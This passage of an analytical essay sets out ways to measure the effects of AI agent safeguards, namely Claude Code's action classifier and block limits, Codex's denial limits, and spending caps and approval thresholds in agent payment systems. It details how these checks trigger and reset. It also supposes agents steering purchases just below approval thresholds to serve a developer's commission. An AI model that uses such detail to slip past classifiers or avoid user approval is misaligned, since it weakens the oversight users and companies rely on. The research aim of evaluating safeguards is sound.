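where the prediction comes from the trend in r(15) to r(19). This removes the difference in session length, because each session contributes only the minutes it lasted within the ten-minute period. It still assumes that the sessions change smoothly from one block to the next. There is also only one point after the limit, because the session total resets once it reaches 20.

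The limit of three consecutive blocks allows a stronger design if the classifier's score is available. Among sessions with two blocks in a row, the analyst can compare those where the next action scores just above the classifier's cutoff with those where it scores just below. An action just above the cutoff is blocked and a prompt appears, while an action just below it runs and resets the count to zero. The design uses the score because the count has no near misses. The estimate would combine the effects of the block and the prompt, so the analyst should compare it with the effect of an ordinary block that doesn't reach the limit.

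The prompt may also be a smaller treatment than it appears. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action, so reaching the limit may lead to only one prompt. Automated runs with nobody to answer have no prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such runs at the limit, but by November it refused the action and let Claude continue.

Codex stops its current turn, meaning its work on one user message, after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Because old denials drop out of the 50, a turn can reach nine and then fall back to eight while the agent keeps working. Turns that reach ten can therefore be compared with turns that reached nine and continued, as well as with those that ended at nine, although turns that reach ten are still likely to be more troublesome. Codex's code is public, so a company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning its developers a limit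 of, say, three or five consecutive denials.

### What the usage figures can't show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a 97% approval rate for permission prompts, compared with 93% in March. The two figures may not cover the same users, so they don't establish a trend.

Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks turned off, and that 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Anthropic recommends working without checks only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the user's system, but the figures don't separate this use from riskier use. An RD study would miss sessions without checks, since their actions never get a score.

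The figure that looks most like an effect is the rate of serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Such harm, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

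However, users chose their own mode, and some choose manual review for the work where serious harm is most likely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. Such choices would make manual approval look worse than it is, because manual sessions would include more of the riskiest work. Session length could bias the result the other way, because auto mode lets Claude work for longer, with more opportunities to cause harm.

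Restricting the comparison to flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose both modes cause serious harm in 63 of every 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag every harmful session. If they flag a total of 1,000 sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions each mode had and how many were flagged.

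The change in the default mode would allow a better comparison. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. A researcher could measure the change in harm per session on the affected plans, across all modes, and subtract the change among enterprise customers. People who had already chosen a default kept it, so the estimate would apply to those whom the new default moved into auto mode. Unlike RD at the classifier's cutoff, this comparison would include any harm from people taking less care because they know a classifier checks the agent's actions. To separate that harm from the harm the classifier prevents, the researcher would still need records of how people reviewed the work.

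### What a usable log would contain

Claude Code's records include some of what an RD study needs. The table compares those needs with the records Anthropic documents for its customers.

| Field | Why the study needs it | In the documented records |
|---|---|---|
| Unrounded score at each stage, with the cutoff in force | Shows which actions were near misses | No score described |
| Verdict at each stage | Separates flagged actions from blocked ones | Final verdict only |
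| Rule that let an action skip the classifier | Shows which actions are missing and why | Not identified |
| Classifier model, product version and rules | Keeps scores comparable | Product version, optional |
| Link from each retry to the first attempt | Supplies the right running variable | Partly, through the message identifier |
| Both block counts before each action | Shows when a limit takes effect | Not described |
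| Everything the classifier read | Allows replays | Partly, if the company turns on content logging |
| Whether the user saw a prompt, and for how long | Shows whether the treatment reached anyone | Waiting time and answer for each prompt |
| Files the user opened, changed or undid later | Measures care after the check | Not described |

The records must also distinguish actions the classifier blocked from actions denied because it failed. Anthropic lets companies run their own code whenever auto mode denies an action, including when the classifier gave no verdict. A network fault may have nothing to do with how risky the action was, so denials without a verdict don't belong above the cutoff. When Claude Code settles an action automatically, Anthropic often records only that the decision came from the configuration, which could mean a user's rule, a company policy or the current mode.

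Outcomes are the hardest data to collect because people often review an agent's work in a separate editor that the agent doesn't monitor. A company could match Claude Code's records with those from its editors and code repositories by session and time. This would amount to close surveillance of its developers, who may check the agent's work more carefully than usual if they know their checking is being recorded.

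Neither the agent nor the user should have access to the scores during a session, because a visible score would make manipulation easy.

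## Spending caps in agent payments and how agents respond to them

A shopper and a shopping agent may both know the exact spending limit, whereas users of coding agents don't see the classifier's score. If an agent pays just under a $100 limit, the user or the agent may have deliberately stayed below it, or the item may have cost $99.99.

### What happens at each limit

Circle's agent wallets have four hard caps. To replace the default, a user has to set all four, and none can be larger than the next.

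Fireblocks, which holds digital currency for companies, offers both hard caps and an approval threshold. A company could, for example, require a manager's approval for payments above $50 and reject all payments above $200. Fireblocks enforces these limits when the agent asks it to sign a payment, so the agent's own code contains no spending limit. The agent also can't spend more than its account balance.

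| Limit | Amount compared with it | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, per transaction | One transfer | Refusal |
| Circle, daily, weekly and monthly | Total for the period, including the new transfer | Refusal |
| Fireblocks, per transaction | One payment | Refusal |
| Fireblocks, hourly or daily | Total for the period | Refusal |
| Fireblocks, approval threshold | One payment | Prompt on a person's phone |
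| Google's Agent Payments Protocol, price limit | Price of the purchase | Outside the user's advance permission |

Google's AP2 protocol is a standard for recording what a user authorized. *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes two records. The first is signed and holds the user's instructions, which can include a price limit. The second confirms the specific purchase. Either the user approves that purchase directly or the agent completes it within the limits of the instructions. A purchase above the price limit therefore seems to need the user's approval, but the analysis does not specify whether the user gets a prompt or the payment fails.

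A price limit may also affect who bears a loss. US law typically limits what consumers owe for unauthorized credit card payments to $50, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects disputes to depend on whether the agent stayed within its authority. If an agent must ask before spending more than $100, a user who approved a $105 purchase probably has a weaker case than one whose agent chose a $95 item alone. Disputes could therefore be rarer above $100 even if prompts make nobody more careful, so the dispute rate would be a poor measure of how careful users are.

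### After a refusal

No purchase goes through above a hard cap, so researchers can compare only what people do later. Even that comparison is flawed, because a refused purchase leaves the user with more money than a completed one.

Suppose two users each plan to spend $300 in a month under a $100 cap on single purchases. One buys a $99 item and has $201 left. The other requests a $101 item, is refused and still has $300. If both spend the rest, the second user's later spending is $99 higher, even though the refusal may not have changed their attitude. The share of later purchases that the user checks is a better outcome to measure than later spending because it doesn't automatically rise with the money left over. The researcher should also link a refused request to any cheaper replacement, as with an agent's retries after a block.

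Another useful outcome is whether the user raises the cap within, say, a week, since users on both sides of the cutoff can do this. Refunds are less useful as an outcome for the payments that Fireblocks handles, because digital currency transfers are irreversible and the buyer depends on the seller to send the money back.

By default, a Fireblocks agent checks its balance before it pays and doesn't request a signature if the account can't cover the price. These refusals may never be recorded, and a researcher who counted only the payments that Fireblocks rejected would miss them.

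### Prices that end in 99 cents

Shops set many prices at $99.99, so purchases cluster just below a $100 cap even when nobody is avoiding it. Circle rejects only requests that exceed a cap, so payments of exactly $100, such as round-number donations, also fall on the permitted side. A density test at $100 would probably find a large jump even in data from before the cap existed.

Sales tax can help show whether payments cluster just below the $100 cap because of shop prices or because people or agents are avoiding the cap. The cap applies to the whole payment, including tax, so a $99.99 item is under the cap in a state without sales tax but over it with an 8% tax, which brings the total to $107.99. A cluster caused by shop prices should therefore move with the local tax rate, while one caused by avoidance should stay just below $100 after tax.

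### Daily and monthly totals

A daily cap applies to a running total, so the order of purchases determines which one the system refuses. If a user with a $100 cap tries to buy items for $60, $30 and $20 in that order, the system refuses the $20 item, but in the reverse order it refuses the $60 item. Refused purchases also tend to come late in the day and from people who buy a lot.

The analyst needs the total that each request would have produced, because the cap keeps the actual total from ever going above $100. With several caps in force, as at Circle, the quantity that matters is the room left under the tightest one:

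room = min(T, D − d, W − w, M − m)

The room for a purchase is the smallest of T, D − d, W − w and M − m, where T is the cap on one transaction, D, W and M are the daily, weekly and monthly caps, and d, w and m are the amounts already spent in each period. The running variable is the price minus the room, and the system refuses the purchase if this difference is above zero. For example, if the caps are $50 per transaction, $100 per day, $300 per week and $800 per month, a user who has spent $70 today, $280 this week and $500 this month has $20 of room, the smallest of $50, $30, $20 and $300. The system would refuse a $25 purchase because of the weekly cap.

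The analyst should estimate the effect separately for each cap, because caps differ in how agents can get around them and in how long a refusal delays a purchase. If a daily cap resets at midnight, a refusal at 11 p.m. delays the purchase by one hour and a refusal at 9 a.m. delays it by 15 hours.

One advantage of cumulative caps for research is that the remaining allowance is rarely a round number. Someone who has spent $62.58 of a $100 daily allowance has $37.42 left, and shops have no reason to set prices just below that. Across many users and days, purchases priced at $99.99 therefore fall at varying distances from the cutoff instead of bunching just below it. Analysts should exclude each day's first purchase, when the full $100 remains. The advantage disappears if the user or the agent tracks the remaining allowance and chooses purchases to fit it.

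It also disappears for very small payments. Fireblocks suggests a cap of 1 USDC or less per payment for agents that pay websites one request at a time. These agents approach their daily cap in tiny steps, so every agent that reaches the cap was just below it first, as with Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks.

Circle's totals can also differ from actual spending when an agent exchanges one currency for another. The agent first gives another program permission to draw a certain amount, and Circle counts the full amount when that permission is given. The other program can later draw on an existing permission outside Circle, without these checks. The recorded total is therefore the right running variable for studying the cap, but it may be a poor measure of what the agent spent.

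### Caps that users choose

People who set their own cap usually have some purchases in mind. A user who wants an agent to renew a $180 subscription might set a cap of $200, so the payment falls just below the cap because the user chose the cap to fit it. If an analyst pooled many such users and measured how far each payment was from its cap, the payments would bunch just below the cap even though nobody had changed a purchase.

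A default cap doesn't fully solve this. Suppose 1,000 people start with Circle's default of 100 USDC a month, and the 200 who expect to spend more replace it. The 800 who keep the default will rarely try to exceed it, so there will be few requests just above 100 USDC even if none of them is avoiding the cap. Circle labels each limit as custom or default, but using those labels to study the 800 separately creates this gap. It would be better to keep all 1,000 and classify them by the cap they had when they signed up. If Circle raised the default for new customers, comparing everyone who joined shortly before the change with everyone who joined shortly after would show the effect of the default, including its effect on who replaces it.

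### Purchases under other caps

Purchases by people with a different cap can show how many purchases would have fallen just below $100 even without a cap at that amount. In this invented example, a company assigns caps of $100 and $150 to similar teams. The table shows monthly purchase requests per 1,000 users, including refused ones.

| Amount after tax | Users with a $150 cap | Users with a $100 cap | Difference |
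|---|---|---|---|
| $80.01–$90 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| $90.01–$100 | 200 | 245 | +45 |
| $100.01–$110 | 80 | 45 | −35 |
| $110.01–$120 | 60 | 50 | −10 |

Among users with a $100 cap, requests fall from 245 below $100 to 45 above it. They also fall from 200 to 80 among users for whom $100 has no significance, so the cap accounts for only part of the drop: 45 extra requests below $100 and 35 fewer above it. A researcher who saw only the capped users might attribute the whole drop to the cap.

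The first row is a check on whether the groups are alike, since a $100 cap shouldn't affect many $85 purchases. The comparison would be much weaker if people had chosen their own caps. Comparing the same users before and after a cap avoids that problem, but prices and needs change over time. If a company has before-and-after records for both users who received a new cap and users whose cap stayed the same, it can subtract the change in the second group from the change in the first.

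Even this comparison shows only that the cap moved 45 requests. It can't show whether the user or the agent moved them.

### When the agent stays under the number

Agents sometimes treat a budget as a ceiling when the user didn't mean it as one. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, each with and without extended reasoning, on 291 shopping tasks in a simulated store. The agent had to put together a basket of items and choose among coupons. The request gave the budget as an upper limit, "around" some amount, or a range.

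| Budget wording | Answers within the budget |
|---|---|
| Upper limit | 85% |
| "Around" an amount | 49% |
| Explicit range | 87% |

Requests for an approximate amount are more fairly compared with requests that state a range than with those that set an upper limit, because an agent can satisfy an upper limit by spending very little. Li and colleagues calculated the acceptable range in the same way for approximate amounts and stated ranges, at roughly 15% on either side of what a suitable basket cost, and in effect chose the wording at random. A request for "around 300 yuan" might have a range of 250 to 350. The agents could usually hit such a range when the request stated it, so the vaguer wording caused most of the failures.

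With that wording, 36% of answers fell below the range. Li and colleagues infer that agents often read "around" as an upper limit. Agents may also economize unless the user gives them a minimum, and the requests asked them to make the best use of coupons. Li and colleagues surveyed 35 people, who were more flexible. The median respondent would accept a total from 17% below the stated amount to 13% above it.

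If users ask for chairs at "around $100" and their company requires approval above $100, agents that treat the requested price as a maximum will keep many purchases below the approval threshold, even though the users might have been happy to pay $108 and answer an approval prompt. A researcher who saw these purchases cluster below $100 could wrongly conclude that they were kept low to avoid approval. However, some would fall well below $85, so the excess would be more spread out than the usual spike at the threshold.

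Agents respond much more strongly when the user calls a number a limit. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) offered 16 models an otherwise attractive item at prices set to different percentages of the user's stated maximum. Under instructions that left the agent fairly free, the models went ahead with 91–99% of purchases at prices from 12% to 90% of the maximum, but only 0.4% at 120%. No payment software enforced the maximum, so the drop came from the models' own decisions. If a company tells its agent about the cap, the system may therefore record almost no requests above it, leaving researchers little to compare with the purchases below it.

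Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, also found that agents do well with explicit budgets. They gave 12 models 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers with real digital currency. In tasks focused on buying within a budget, 304 of 324 runs succeeded. Across all tasks, 175 of 960 runs failed, and 119 of those had a payment or budget error. Chen and colleagues don't list overspending as the main cause of any failure. The most common causes were paying twice for the same thing and paying more than the listed price, with 55 runs each. However, they say the budget capped what the agent paid for data, so the software may have made overspending impossible.

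An agent can also stay within its budget and still spend badly. In one task with a budget of $0.024, a seller asked for a second payment for a document that the agent had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document elsewhere for $0.010 and spent $0.022 in total. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the seller another $0.001 and failed the task, although its total of $0.013 was further below the limit. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in every task in the budget group but in only 27% of those with dishonest sellers. A spending cap would do little to prevent those failures because each wrongful charge was so small.

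### Agents with other motives

An agent may also have goals chosen by its developer. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies income tax when an AI agent helps decide how much a person works. The government sees the person's income but not how the agent turned their wishes into working hours, so the same response to a tax can be good or bad for the worker. An appendix applies this to bunching and shows that if an agent moved people to a tax threshold, the number who bunch there doesn't by itself show how the move affects their welfare.

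This part of the work is purely theoretical, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment used flat tax rates with no threshold. The experiment showed that models resolve conflicting goals differently. Each model chose weekly hours from a list that gave a score for each option. When told only to get the highest score for the worker, the models did so in all 450 runs. The researchers then added a platform's goal of getting more work done. Claude still chose the highest-scoring hours for the worker in 711 of 720 runs. A small GPT model chose longer hours in 196 runs and shorter hours in 11, while GLM more often chose shorter hours.

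A shopping agent could face a similar conflict. Its developer may earn a commission on each sale and lose some sales when users have to approve them. If purchases above $100 need approval, the agent might choose a $98 item over a better one for $106. One of Shimizu and colleagues' prompts told the agent that the user didn't want to hear from it unless truly necessary, which could have the same effect without a commercial motive. An economist who used the gap in purchases just above $100 to estimate how much users dislike approval requests would then be measuring the effect of the agent's instructions.

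A cap could also increase spending. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight models on a game in which players choose a basket of prizes and can spend points to see what is inside. When the game offered one basket as the default, people's average earnings rose from about 161 points to 175. Four of the models, including GPT-4o, earned the same 179.54 points, which suggests that they accepted the default every time. The default was usually a good choice in this game, but an agent that always accepts defaults is easy to steer.

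These models are long out of date, and Cherep and colleagues didn't test spending caps. But an agent given a $100 cap might treat it as a suggested amount and spend $95 on something the user would have paid $60 for. Such purchases would bunch near the cap and leave a gap at lower amounts instead of above it, so the comparison with users who have a different cap could reveal the effect.

### Separating the user from the agent

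The most direct test is for a company to hide the cap from a randomly chosen group of agents, while users still know it and the payment system still enforces it. Fireblocks' arrangement makes this easy because the limits are outside the agent's code. If there were 45 extra requests per 1,000 users just below $100 when agents were given the cap and 15 when they weren't, giving them the cap would account for 30 of the 45.

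The remaining 15 might not all come from users' dislike of the cap, since a user can mention the cap in a request and an agent can work it out after a refusal. The analyst should therefore use only requests made before the first refusal and separately examine those in which the user stated the cap. The test would also cause more refusals, a modest drawback if the agent can quickly find another item.

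Existing logs may be enough for a second test if they contain the user's instruction, the agent's first proposal and the final purchase. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping similar records for agents that affect people's income. When the instruction includes an amount, the analyst can divide the total change into two parts:

final amount − requested amount = (first proposal − requested amount) + (final amount − first proposal)

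The agent accounts for the difference between the requested amount and its proposal, and the user accounts for the difference between the proposal and the final purchase. If someone asks for a chair at about $110 and accepts the agent's proposal of $98, the agent accounts for the $12 reduction. If the agent proposes $108 and the user swaps it for a $99 chair, the agent accounts for $2 and the user for $9. This method does not detect avoidance that happens before the request, as when a user who would have liked a $110 chair asks for one under $100. Comparing the amounts that users request under different caps would help detect it.

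A company can also replay old requests in a simulated shop, changing only the cap that the agent sees. No user takes part, so any change in the average amount comes from the agent. Each request would need many runs because an agent's choices vary. Li and colleagues built the kind of simulated store this requires, with a fixed catalog of about 4.3 million ordinary products as well as takeout items. The company could also replace "around $100" with "between $85 and $115" in the replayed requests. If the pile-up below $100 disappeared, the likely cause would be how the agent reads the word "around".

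Model updates offer another check. If the bunching changes on the day a company switches models, while its users and caps stay the same, the agent probably causes at least part of the bunching.

### Where people would let an agent buy

A dollar threshold makes sense only if price is a good guide to when an agent should ask. Shimizu and colleagues had 15 people take the role of a shopper and decide whether an agent should not buy, should ask first or could buy without asking. The study used 270 cases in fashion and hotel booking. One person judged every case and the others judged 60 each. The researchers varied one or two features at a time, such as whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern, whether the shopper could return the item, how the price compared with the shopper's maximum, and whether stock was running low.

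Even when everything was favorable, people let the agent buy without asking in only 26 of 63 judgments. They were more willing to let it book hotels (50% of judgments) than buy clothes (25%). Agreement between people was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about price and taste, and agreed most about whether the purchase was reversible.

Nobody judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could be carelessness. But a statistical model fitted to a person's own judgments predicted their other judgments with 55–93% accuracy, compared with 30–68% for a model fitted to everyone else's, and random answers wouldn't produce that difference. The participants were playing a role with no money at stake. Two of them were also authors of the study, although excluding them didn't change the main results.

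A single $100 threshold therefore applies the same rule to very different decisions. Many people would want to approve a $60 coat they can't return but not a $140 hotel room they can cancel. The mix of returnable purchases and final sales near a threshold affects the RD estimate in the same way as the mix of users who have seen few or many prompts. Estimating the effect separately for returnable purchases and final sales would help, provided agents don't switch to returnable items to avoid a prompt.

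A company could instead set its threshold on a score predicting whether the particular user would want to be asked. Shimizu and colleagues found that 30–40 of a person's own judgments were enough to predict whether they would let the agent buy without asking, with a median accuracy of 79%. This is a modest improvement on always predicting "ask", which would be right roughly two thirds of the time. Such a score would still suit RD better than a dollar amount, because shop prices wouldn't heap just below the cutoff, and staying below it would be hard as long as neither the user nor the agent could see the score.
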